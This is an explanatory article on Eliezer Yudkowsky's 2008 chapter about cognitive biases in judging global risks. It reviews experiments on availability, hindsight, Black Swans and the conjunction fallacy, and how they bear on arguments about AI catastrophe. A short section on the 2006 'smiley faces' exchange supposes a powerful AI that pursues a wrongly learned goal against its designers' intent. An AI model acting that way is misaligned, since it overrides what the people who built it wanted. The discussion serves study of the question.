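# Cognitive biases in judging global risks, and their use in arguments about AI catastrophe

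## The 2008 chapter and the research it drew on

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement that runs in a predictable direction and recurs across groups of people. Psychologists have studied such errors in many experiments since the early 1970s, mostly by asking small questions with known answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), applied this research to a much larger question: how well do people judge dangers that could kill most or all of humanity? *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky 2008, hereafter the biases chapter) covers ten kinds of error and the experiments behind them. *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky 2008, hereafter the AI chapter), in the same book, uses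 some of those errors to argue that people would underestimate the danger from AI.

### Heuristics, biases and logical errors

The research programme goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they proposed that people estimating a probability seldom calculate it. Instead, people rely on a few quick methods, called heuristics, which usually give a good enough answer.

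The article explains heuristics and biases by analogy with eyesight. People judge distance partly by clarity, so the sharper an object looks, the nearer it seems. This rule works fairly well because, within any one scene, distant objects do look blurrier than near ones. But people overestimate distances on hazy days, when everything looks blurred, and underestimate them on very clear days. The rule is the heuristic, and the error it produces, which is predictable from the weather, is the bias.

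Tversky and Kahneman described three heuristics people use to make judgements under uncertainty. Under representativeness, people judge how likely a thing is to belong to a class by how much it resembles the class. Under availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Under anchoring, they start from some number and adjust it, usually too little.

One of the experiments on representativeness shows how the psychologists detected a bias. Subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 professionals, and gave the probability that each sketch described an engineer and not a lawyer. One group believed that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, another group the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a sketch equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits an engineer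 than a lawyer. That factor is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one divides the first group's odds by the second's:

(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = (7/3)² ≈ 5.44

The first group's odds should have been more than five times the second's, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. Both put the probability that a man called Dick was an engineer at 50 per cent, though the experimenters had written his sketch to carry no useful information. When subjects had no sketch at all, they correctly used the base rate, which is the share of engineers in the pool (70 or 30 per cent). An uninformative sketch was enough to make them ignore it.

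Several of these errors persisted when subjects earned money for correct answers, so Tversky and Kahneman did not attribute them to wishful thinking. Researchers with extensive statistical training avoided the elementary mistakes but made similar ones in less transparent problems, at least when they answered by intuition. The finding about trained researchers matters more for global risks, because many of the scientists, officials, funders and forecasters who judge the likelihood or severity of these risks are experts.

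A logical error is a set of judgements that cannot all be right whatever the facts are. Rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone is one, because p(A & B) ≤ p(A) holds in every possible case. Many biases involve no such error. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of a gambler who thinks that tails becomes more likely with each head in a row. His probabilities can be consistent with one another, but they are wrong because of a fact about coins, that earlier tosses do not affect later ones. Similarly, a subject who said 50 per cent in the engineer experiment need not have contradicted himself, and the error showed only when the experimenters compared the groups.

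Finding a bias usually takes an outside check, such as a known answer or a second group of subjects. Nobody knows the probability of human extinction this century. An estimate of it can be badly biased and still be internally consistent, and a critic who calls it biased has to rely on experiments about other topics. Yudkowsky acknowledged near the end of the biases chapter that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks (risks of extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential), and he thought there should be.

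This research programme was well established before the 2008 chapter was written. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported in *This Week's Citation Classic* that more than 420 publications had cited their 1974 article, and Kahneman discussed the same problems again in his Nobel Prize lecture in December 2002.

### The book and its two chapters

Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks* on 3 July 2008. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Milan Ćirković, an astronomer, edited the book, and Martin Rees wrote the foreword. A global catastrophic risk is any danger that could bring death and destruction on a worldwide scale (Oxford Martin School, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008). The book covers natural catastrophes, nuclear war, terrorism, global warming, biological weapons, totalitarianism, nanotechnology, AI and social collapse, as well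 as general questions of how to predict and manage catastrophes (Future of Humanity Institute, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, announcement page). Chapter 5, on biases, belongs with the general questions, and chapter 15 is about AI.

On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) sent drafts of both chapters to several mailing lists on AI and transhumanism, in a message titled *Two draft papers*. He presented the biases draft as an introduction that should be useful to anyone new to the experiments, whether or not they were interested in global risks. He presented the AI draft as the new standard introduction to "Friendly AI", his name for AI designed to be safe and benevolent. He advised people who meant to read both to start with the biases draft. He did not explain why he had written two chapters, but the order makes sense because the AI draft opens with a claim about how people judge AI, namely that its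 greatest danger is that people decide too early that they understand it (Yudkowsky, 2006).

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote one of the first replies to the two drafts. In *Two draft papers* (Hanson, 2006), he called the biases chapter "excellent" but was not persuaded by the one on AI. He could not see why a single isolated AI system should go suddenly from negligible to overwhelming power, and he thought Yudkowsky had based this step on unarticulated intuitions. His objection was about how knowledge accumulates and spreads, not about psychology.

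The printed version follows *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft dated 31 August, almost sentence by sentence. By May 2007, people were reading it as a general primer. The blogger behind *Heuristics and Biases* (2007), who had a copy from Yudkowsky, called it the best discussion of the subject they had read.

The chapter cites nothing later than 2005, which limits how far readers can rely on it now. Yudkowsky told sceptical readers that researchers had already tried the obvious ways of making the effects disappear and had found the results robust. He was describing the literature of the time, so his claim needs checking against later work for each bias.

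### The catalogue

The biases chapter opens with the argument that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, since even reckless scientists and meddling governments need a world in which to pursue their aims. Yudkowsky concluded that "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake." This is a fair reason to study mistakes, but it does not establish that the fatal mistake would be one that psychologists have measured. One of the chapter's own examples resulted from a gap in physics, which knowing about heuristics would not have filled. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the physicists expected four to eight megatons and got fifteen because they had left a reaction in lithium-7 out of the calculation.

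The chapter has an introduction (5.1), ten sections on errors (5.2 to 5.11), "A final caution" (5.12) and a conclusion (5.13). In the caution, Yudkowsky warned readers against using the list of errors to dismiss their opponents. The last column of the table below shows which judgement each error mainly distorts: how probable an event is, how much it matters, or whether to act. Yudkowsky did not sort the errors this way.

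| Heading | The error | Judgement it mainly distorts |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Availability | Judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind | Probability |
| 5.3 Hindsight bias | Overestimating, after learning the outcome, how predictable it was | Probability |
| 5.4 Black Swans | Failing to allow for rare, enormous events outside past experience | Probability, action |
| 5.5 The conjunction fallacy | Judging "A and B" more probable than A alone | Probability |
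| 5.6 Confirmation bias | Seeking evidence that fits one's view and scrutinising unwelcome evidence harder | Any of the three |
| 5.7 Anchoring, adjustment, and contamination | Adjusting too little from a starting number, even an irrelevant one | Probability, other quantities |
| 5.8 The affect heuristic | Judging risks and benefits from one overall good or bad feeling | Probability, value |
| 5.9 Scope neglect | Valuing a problem almost the same however many lives are at stake | Value |
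| 5.10 Calibration and overconfidence | Being right less often than one's stated confidence implies | Probability |
| 5.11 Bystander apathy | Being less likely to act in an emergency when others are present | Action |

The list is a loose taxonomy. It mixes heuristics (availability, affect) with biases, a logical error (the conjunction fallacy) and "Black Swan", the essayist Nassim Taleb's name for a kind of event. It also covers more than Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 programme, which set motivated errors aside. Yudkowsky gave much of his section on confirmation bias to people who argue their way towards what they want to believe, and he took bystander apathy from social psychology.

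The ten headings also overlap, so they are not ten independent reasons for thinking that people misjudge global risks. Yudkowsky reported that the most widely accepted explanation of scope neglect appeals to the affect heuristic, and he traced one form of overconfidence, giving too narrow a range around an estimate, to anchoring.

The chapter also has no separate heading for base-rate neglect, the error in the engineer experiment. That is a pity, because a sceptic would turn to base rates first on hearing a forecast of something unprecedented, and readers of the chapter learn little about when it is right to do so.

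Yudkowsky deliberately made the catalogue apply to every risk in the book. Asteroids and engineered viruses have little in common physically, but the people who assess them have the same kind of brain. He wanted any committee on a possible physics disaster to include someone who knew how judgement goes wrong. Preferably that person would also be a physicist, since he doubted that a scholar of biases who couldn't read the equations could check the physicists' work.

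The 2008 chapter mentions AI by name in only four places. One refers readers to the AI chapter, and in another Yudkowsky complains about journalists who cite the *Terminator* films. In the other two, he admits that he once felt no anxiety about AI, and that he once put a 90 per cent chance on its arrival between 2005 and 2025, a forecast he had come to regard as "complete gibberish." None of the four is evidence that other people underestimate AI, so that case had to come from the AI chapter.

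### Errors of evaluators and errors of machines

The biases chapter classifies faults in the people who assess an AI system. AI safety researchers also classify faults in the system or its design. For example, its designers may specify the wrong goal, or it may learn a rule that fits its training examples but fails elsewhere. Either kind of fault can occur without the other, so a badly biased evaluator may be assessing a harmless system.

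An exchange from June 2006 contains one error of each sort. Bill Hibbard had proposed in a 2001 article that engineers train simple machines to recognise human happiness in faces and voices, then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that a sufficiently powerful machine of this kind might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. This would be a failure of the machine. A network trained on labelled examples learns some rule that sorts those examples correctly. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody labels one "not a smile". By the time it can make them, human frowns carry too little weight to correct it.

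Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would certainly not be fooled by something that any human can see through. Yudkowsky regarded this as a second mistake, this time by the person evaluating the machine. He wrote that people measure stupidity by distance from their own goals, as he had done himself for some years. In his view, a machine that pursues a different goal is not being fooled. The dispute over smiley faces depends on how learning algorithms generalise, which experiments on human judgement cannot settle.

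### Probability, value and action

The three judgements in the table's last column come apart more clearly with a little arithmetic. Suppose that a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, and that the catastrophe would do a loss of *L*. On an ordinary expected-value reckoning the precaution is worth taking when

Δp × L > c

(with the cost and the loss in the same units). An evaluator can misjudge Δp, an error of probability, or *L*, an error of value. The evaluator can also get both right, see that the precaution is worth its cost, and still do nothing.

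With eight billion people alive, a precaution that cuts the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 saves 800,000 lives in expectation. One evaluator might wrongly put the reduction at one in a million, while another gets the probability right but responds to eight billion deaths as if they were 80 million. Both would value the precaution at 8,000 lives. Nobody could tell from their decisions alone which error each had made, but better evidence about the hazard would help only the first.

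Most of the biases in the catalogue are errors about probability. Scope neglect is the clearest example of an error about value, and bystander apathy the clearest example of one about action. But bystander apathy can also involve a judgement of probability, since people who see others staying calm may conclude that there is no emergency.

Yudkowsky said people sometimes asked him why, if an existential risk is real, more people aren't doing something about it. He offered four explanations without separating questions of probability, value and action. People may be overconfident, or unable to recall any past extinction. They may prefer charitable projects with a better chance of success and neglect the size of the stakes. Or they may be looking to see whether anyone else is reacting. The first two explanations concern probability, the third value and the fourth action. All four assume, as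 the question does, that the risk is real. They leave out people who have looked into the risk and correctly concluded that its probability is very low, and whose outward behavior is the same as everyone else's.

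## Availability, hindsight and evidence from fiction

One reason Yudkowsky gave for people doing so little about existential risk was that nobody can recall an extinction. This explanation relies on the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The heuristic is usually sensible, since common events leave more memories than rare ones, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. For instance, most people guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words are easier to recall by their first letter.

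Availability distorts the judgement of a risk only if some dangers leave more or stronger memories than their frequency warrants, perhaps because newspapers cover them disproportionately. People must also rely on those memories when they estimate the risk, without correcting for where the memories came from. There is good evidence that newspapers cover some dangers disproportionately, but much weaker evidence that people's estimates follow that coverage.

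### Judging causes of death

In the classic study, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon. They asked which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a random American, and by what factor. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of the students chose stroke. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes did. They also thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which in fact killed 15 times as many.

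In another experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly deaths from each of 41 causes. The experimenters gave each student one true figure to start from. The table shows some average estimates from the students whose starting figure was 50,000 deaths in motor accidents.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by vitamins | 1 | 237 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
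| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, which Lichtenstein and colleagues called the primary bias. They also gave very different estimates for causes that were about equally common, such as tornadoes and lightning. The researchers called this the secondary bias and attributed it partly to availability. The causes that the students overestimated, compared with others of similar frequency, included tornadoes, floods and homicide, which are sensational. Most of those they underestimated, such as diabetes and asthma, are undramatic. Lightning is an exception, since it is about as dramatic as a tornado but the students still underestimated it by this measure.

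The researchers also went through 184 days of the local newspaper. It never mentioned deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. It reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. In a follow-up, Combs and Slovic (1979) counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. *Charting Death* quotes them as finding about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases.

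According to Yudkowsky, Combs and Slovic found very high correlations, .85 and .89, between people's errors and selective reporting. The biases chapter doesn't mention the weaker correlations in the original study, where the number of deaths reported in the newspaper correlated at .56 and .54 with the two groups' estimates, and at .59 and .56 with their secondary bias. The two studies measured coverage differently, so the figures need not conflict, but the original data show only a moderate link. The correlations also cannot show that newspapers caused the errors, because editors may print more about the deaths that already frighten their readers.

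Telling people about the bias did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained to 30 students how publicity and vivid memories could mislead them, and asked them to guard against it. These students did no better than those in the original experiment. In a second attempt, the researchers asked people to improve on earlier wrong answers. On average, 53.8 per cent of those who had heard about the sources of error got closer to the truth, against 52.4 per cent of those who had not.

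### Other explanations of the same data

The primary bias may have little to do with availability. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, considered a rival explanation, regression to the mean. Suppose that people keep a roughly accurate but noisy record of how often things happen. Their estimates will then drift towards the middle of the range, so that low figures come out too high and high figures too low. A simple version of this, on a logarithmic scale, is

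log(estimate) = *m* + *k* × (log(actual) − *m*), with *k* between 0 and 1

where *m* is the logarithm of a typical number of deaths and a smaller *k* means noisier knowledge. If the typical number is 1,000 and *k* is one half, a cause that kills 10 people gets an estimate of 100, and one that kills 100,000 gets an estimate of 10,000. This reproduces the primary bias without any sensational newspapers. Leaning towards the average can even be a good policy for someone with uncertain knowledge, because it reduces the typical size of their errors.

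Hertwig and colleagues pointed out that researchers had mostly used availability to explain results after the fact, without testing specific predictions from it. They compared four possible mechanisms on three sets of risks. In one, people count the deaths they can recall among family, friends and acquaintances. In another, they go by how familiar the name of the risk is, which the researchers measured by how often it appeared in print. The other two were regressed frequency, as above, and judging a risk by the average for its category, such as natural hazards. Counting deaths in one's own circle and regressed frequency matched people's choices best, and did so almost equally well. The results therefore supported some form of availability, but one based on deaths among people's own contacts rather than in the news.

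Regression to the mean cannot explain the secondary bias, because regression alone should produce similar estimates for tornadoes and lightning if their actual frequencies are similar. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, therefore asked whether people overestimate dramatic causes of death in particular. He searched 816 articles for studies that had repeated the 1978 experiment and also measured media coverage, and found two, one German and one Swiss. He compared how the causes ranked by actual deaths, media coverage and people's estimates.

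The media gave dramatic deaths too much weight in all three datasets, and still seem to do so. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news* counted 323 deaths from heart disease for every mention in US newspapers from 1999 to 2020, and found homicide about 100 times more newsworthy. But only the 1978 participants clearly overestimated dramatic deaths. Pachur tested for overestimation with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The Bayes factors were about 8 to 1 for an effect in the 1978 data, between 4 and 5 to 1 against one in each of the German and Swiss datasets, and about 7 to 1 against one in all three datasets together. Deaths in people's own circles predicted their estimates in all three datasets, while media coverage did so only in the 1978 data.

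This seriously weakens one of the best-known findings in the field, but does not conclusively refute it. Pachur worked on both of the later studies, which had only 45 and 85 participants. He also compared ranks, which can miss errors of size that leave the order unchanged. He noted that media coverage may still affect how worried people are, or which dangers they discuss, even if it doesn't change their estimates of how many people die. The 1978 study still shows that people are bad at estimating numbers of deaths, but it no longer gives much support to the idea that news coverage causes their errors.

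### Floods as an upper bound

In his argument about extinction, Yudkowsky uses a different part of the availability literature, on people who live on flood plains. Many of them refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised and priced far below its value. Kates (1962) suggested that they are "prisoners of their experience" who treat the worst flood they remember as the worst they need to worry about.

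Dams and levees can make this worse. Yudkowsky, citing Burton and colleagues (1978), reports that they reduce the number of floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the average damage per year goes up. As an invented example, suppose a valley floods every five years and each flood does $1 million of damage, an average of $200,000 a year. A levee then stops all but one flood every 50 years, and people build houses behind it. If that flood does $20 million of damage, the average doubles to $400,000 a year.

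Yudkowsky drew from this the general lesson that people don't extrapolate from small hazards to large ones. A society that suffers regular small disasters will prepare only for those, and will not prepare at all once it has eliminated them.

The flood findings need not contradict the table above, in which students in Oregon put flood deaths at about four times the true number. The students were estimating a national total for a named cause of death, while people on flood plains were deciding whether to pay to insure against a flood larger than any they had seen. The flood findings are closer to the case of extinction, because they concern an event worse than anything in memory. But they are harder to interpret as evidence of how people judge probability, because people can refuse insurance for reasons other than a low estimate of the risk, such as a shortage of cash.

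### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias makes a known outcome look more predictable than it was. In an experiment that Yudkowsky credits to Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), students read about an unfamiliar conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. The possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. The experimenters told each of four groups that a different outcome had happened, and told a fifth group nothing. All five groups then gave the probabilities they would have assigned to each outcome beforehand. Each of the four groups gave the outcome it had been told a substantially higher probability than any other group did. At least three of these groups had been told something false, so real knowledge of the war cannot explain the result.

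Hindsight bias should therefore affect how people judge good outcomes as well as bad ones. If a dangerous crisis ends peacefully, people may later feel that the peaceful ending was inevitable, and so learn too little from the crisis. This extrapolates from an experiment on an obscure war, but it may matter more for global risks than hindsight about disasters, since humanity has survived every crisis so far.

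Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) based an experiment on a real legal case in which a city had chosen not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge. They told participants that the city was negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood from a blockage at the bridge was above 10 per cent. Among participants who had only the information available to the city, 76 per cent concluded that no precautions were necessary. Among those who were also told that a flood had happened, 57 per cent found the city negligent. Among those who were told about the flood and explicitly instructed to avoid hindsight bias, 56 per cent still found it negligent.

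The participants had to judge what the city could have foreseen without knowing that there would be a flood, so they should not have used the flood as evidence. A flood is still some evidence that floods were likely. Someone who thinks a 5 per cent chance and a 20 per cent chance equally plausible should, after one flood, consider the 20 per cent figure four times as plausible, which raises their overall estimate from 12.5 to 17 per cent. The higher estimate would be the right one to use when deciding whether to hire a watcher now.

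Warnings also failed in the causes-of-death study, and Lichtenstein and colleagues cited a 1977 study by Fischhoff as another example. Knowing about a bias doesn't seem to be enough to correct it. This is a problem for the biases chapter, which is itself a long warning, though most of these experiments tested brief instructions rather than serious study.

Yudkowsky's own example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring had lost its flexibility in the cold. In hindsight, it seems obvious that NASA should have acted on the warning signs about the O-rings. Yudkowsky argued that this makes prevention look easier than it was, because NASA would have had to act on every warning that seemed as serious at the time. If there were 100 such warnings, NASA would have had to investigate all 100 to prevent the disaster. His argument depends on how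 many there were, which he did not say. If the O-ring warnings stood out at the time, hindsight bias does not fully explain the criticism of NASA.

### Black Swans

Yudkowsky followed Taleb in blaming availability and hindsight bias together for the failure to guard against Black Swans, the rare and enormous events outside past experience. His example is a financial bet that wins $10 with a probability of 98 per cent and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2 per cent. Its expected value is

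0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000 = −$10.20

so an average player loses about $347 over 34 rounds. But the chance of getting through 34 rounds without a single loss is 0.98³⁴, or about 50 per cent. Half the players will therefore have won $340 and have no bad experience to recall. Taleb described a real trader in this position, who went six years without a bad quarter and made nearly $80 million, then lost $300 million in one catastrophe.

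Availability affects the player before the loss, when only wins come to mind. Afterward, hindsight bias makes the loss seem foreseeable, so the player concludes that losses in general are foreseeable and that a little more care would have avoided this one. Fischhoff (1982) argued that people who underestimate how surprising the past was test their theories about the world very weakly, and so find little reason to change them.

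But the players who see no loss need not be biased about its probability. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones. After 34 wins, it puts the chance of a loss in the next round at 1 in 36, or about 2.8 per cent, which is slightly too high. The player cannot learn from the record that the loss will be $1,000 and not $10. Even a careful person with perfect recall could not learn this, so part of the Black Swan problem comes from missing data rather than bias.

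Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates in economics among its founders, had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own capital, so a fall of less than 4 per cent in the value of its holdings was enough to ruin it. In 1998, after the Asian currency crisis and Russia's default on its bonds, markets moved in ways that had a negligible probability under the fund's model, which was based on historical data. The fund began losing $100 million a day, and on one day it lost more than $500 million.

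Its founders later called the conditions a "10-sigma event", meaning ten standard deviations from the average. In a normal distribution, the probability of a move that large in one direction is about 1 in 10²³. Yudkowsky replied that the event was obviously not that improbable. Anyone who had given even a one-in-a-million chance to the model being badly wrong should have concluded, once the losses came, that the model was badly wrong.

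He also thought that hindsight leads people to learn overly narrow lessons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US aviation authorities banned box-cutters from planes. People had learned to guard against hijackers with box-cutters, but they had not learned the general lesson that unforeseen disasters happen and are worth preparing for.

Taleb gave another reason for poor preparation, which doesn't involve errors of judgement. The cost of preventing a disaster is easy to see, but if the disaster never happens, nobody can tell whether prevention was the reason. Officials who fully understand a risk may still neglect it because they will get no credit for preventing the disaster, and teaching them about cognitive biases would not change that incentive.

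### Generalising from fictional evidence

Few people have experienced a global catastrophe, but many have watched one in a film. Yudkowsky mentioned journalists who cite the *Terminator* films in stories about AI, and others who bring up the Borg from *Star Trek* in stories about brain-computer interfaces. He thought they were recalling the films as if they were historical cases, which had happened once and might happen again, rather than taking them for prophecies. He called this "generalization from fictional evidence" and described it as a mixture of availability and anchoring.

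A film may make a danger seem more likely by making it easy to imagine. It also supplies details, which writers choose because they make a good story. In *The Terminator*, for example, people fight back against machines. A catastrophe that killed everyone in an afternoon would leave little room for a story, so it is harder to picture, whatever its probability. People whose idea of a danger comes from films may therefore prepare for the wrong version of it. Others may find the film silly and dismiss the danger altogether.

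Yudkowsky linked this to good-story bias, which Nick Bostrom had proposed in 2001. Bostrom suspected that people find a scenario plausible partly because it would make a good story. His idea is slightly broader than Yudkowsky's, since a forecast or news report can be a good story without being fiction.

The biases chapter gives no experiment on the effects of films. Yudkowsky argued that if a number shown for a moment can shift people's estimates, then a whole book or film should shift them much more. This is plausible but does not follow, because viewers know a film is fiction and may discount it. The closest evidence is the Swiss study in Pachur's analysis, where people counted the deaths they could recall from the media, including films and novels, for each cause. These counts were not linked to their estimates of how many people actually die. But people judging ordinary causes of death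 can also recall deaths among relatives and neighbours. For a danger that has never killed anyone they know, they may have only films to go on, and Pachur's data don't cover that case.

### Does nobody remembering an extinction make people underestimate it?

Yudkowsky wrote that risks of extinction "may tend to be underestimated" because humanity has never experienced extinction. The flood findings support this, as does the evidence that people judge risks by deaths among those they know, which cannot include deaths from human extinction. Near misses can also be forgotten. Milan Ćirković, one of the book's editors, pointed out to Yudkowsky that the eruption of Toba around 73,000 BCE may have left only a few thousand people alive, but it happened long before anyone could record it in writing.

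In the causes-of-death study, however, having no examples to recall did not lead people to underestimate the risks of vitamin poisoning and smallpox. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked a separate group of 61 students about their experience. None knew anyone who had died of vitamin poisoning, and the local newspaper had not reported a single case. Yet the two groups of students who estimated the number of deaths gave figures of 237 and 44 a year, when the true figure was one. For smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, their estimates were 88 and 37.

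But these students were reading a list of causes of death, from which they could infer that vitamins sometimes kill people. The public gets no such prompt to consider human extinction. The lack of a remembered extinction may therefore mainly stop people from thinking about the risk, and have less effect on the estimates they give when asked. That would still help explain why so few people act, but it would not show that scientists or officials who have considered the question underestimate the risk. They might even overestimate it, as people often do with rare and vivid dangers.

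The lack of past extinctions can also reasonably count as evidence. Humans have lived alongside asteroids and volcanoes for a very long time, which suggests that these rarely wipe out a species like ours. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because no one would be around to observe a record that included human extinction. It is weaker still for new technologies, which have hardly any record. An evaluator who gives a low probability of extinction from an asteroid because it has never happened may therefore be reasoning well, but one who says the same about an engineered virus is making the same mistake as people on a flood plain who assume they are safe because they have never seen a severe flood.

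## The conjunction fallacy and chains of events

People have no past human extinction to recall, but they can still hear stories about a future one. A story that gives a cause and a sequence of events is often easier to believe than a bare prediction of the same outcome, but it is less likely to come true. People who judge the story more likely commit the conjunction fallacy, which breaks the rule that p(A and B) ≤ p(A). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) traced many cases of the fallacy to representativeness, because an extra detail can make something fit a description better.

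### The experiments

The best-known experiment is about Linda, a single, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 students to rank eight statements about her by probability, and 89 per cent ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". Among 32 doctoral students in decision science, 85 per cent did the same. Statistical training helped more when people saw only those two statements and rated each on a scale. In that version, 36 per cent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake.

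Doctors have committed the conjunction fallacy in their own field. In one problem, a patient had a blood clot in the lungs, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91 per cent of the doctors ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Afterwards, 60 of 62 doctors said they had taken each symptom to be one among others, so they had not read "partial paralysis" as "partial paralysis and nothing else".

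Another experiment avoided the word "probability" altogether. Students chose one of three sequences of colours, and would win $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The two that matter were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second is the first with an extra green in front, so anyone who wins with the second would also have won with the first. The chances of getting each sequence from a given starting roll are

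RGRRR: (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) = 2/243, or about 0.82 per cent

GRGRRR: (1/3)⁴ × (2/3)² = 4/729, or about 0.55 per cent

Sixty-five per cent of the 125 students who played for real money bet on the second sequence. The extra green brings its mix of colours closer to that of the die, which is mostly green.

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also put questions about the following year to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average (geometric mean) estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the suspension with the invasion. Yudkowsky pointed out in a blog post, *Conjunction Fallacy*, that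 each group saw only one version, so the first group had no reason to read its question as "a suspension but no invasion".

In the biases chapter, Yudkowsky also described a study by Johnson and colleagues (1993) of business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. On average, they offered $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for the flights in both directions, and $7.44 for the whole trip. The whole-trip policy would cover everything the other two did, but students offered less than half as much for it as for the narrowest one. This is less direct evidence about probability, because the price someone will pay also depends on how much they dread the event.

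### "All of" and "any of"

A companion error concerns longer lists of events. People tend to overestimate the chance that all of several likely things will happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. For seven independent events,

all seven happen, at 90 per cent each: 0.9⁷ ≈ 48 per cent

at least one happens, at 10 per cent each: 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52 per cent

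Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article described an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people bet on drawing marbles from a bag, putting each marble back before drawing again. Most people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red to betting on a single red marble from a bag that was half red. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 per cent red. Both times they chose the bet with the lower chance of winning, but the difference was only two percentage points, so the experiment shows the direction of the error better than its size. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to people anchoring on the 90 or the 10 per cent.

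Yudkowsky suggested that this error may help explain why only 44 per cent of new businesses survive for four years, since a business needs many things to go right and can fail in many ways. But a survival rate doesn't show what the founders expected, and some may have known the odds and thought the risk worth taking.

He applied the research to global risks in two ways. First, he warned against detailed disaster stories. People might pay more for diplomacy to prevent China from starting a war with nanotechnology than for a defence against such an attack from any source, even though the defence covers more cases. Yudkowsky also cited Bruce Schneier, a security expert, who complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism, which took money from emergency services that could respond to any disaster. In another blog post, *Burdensome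 Details*, Yudkowsky asked how a forecaster could know that the country would be China. A vivid story is a poor reason to choose the narrower measure, though that measure may still be better if the broader defence costs more or works less well against each attacker.

Yudkowsky also warned against detailed reassurances, such as a claim that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one could be fatal. His invented example was a claim that nanotechnology is safe because a UN commission will develop it first and stop it spreading until there is a shield against every accident and attack, and that this will last indefinitely. If five such conditions are independent and each is 90 per cent likely, the probability that they all hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

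The 41 per cent is not the chance of extinction, because the commission could fail without anyone building a weapon. The arithmetic also depends on how the five reasons are related. If they are independent safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent disaster, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A critic who hears a long list of reassurances needs to find out whether safety depends on all of them holding or only one.

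Yudkowsky described human extinction in the next century as a "disjunctive" event, meaning that it could happen in any of several ways, including any of the risks in the book or something nobody had foreseen. He thought forecasters avoid such predictions because they make awkward prophecies. The variety of possible causes is a fair argument against dismissing extinction just because no single story about it is convincing. But each way may require a long chain of events, so the number of ways is not enough to determine how likely extinction is.

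### What the experiments show

Yudkowsky wrote that the conjunction fallacy had survived every experimental test meant to disprove it. Richard Loosemore raised an early objection on SL4, a mailing list about AI and the future, in reply to an extract from the draft. Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, argued that people hearing the two statements about Linda would naturally take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case they made no mistake.

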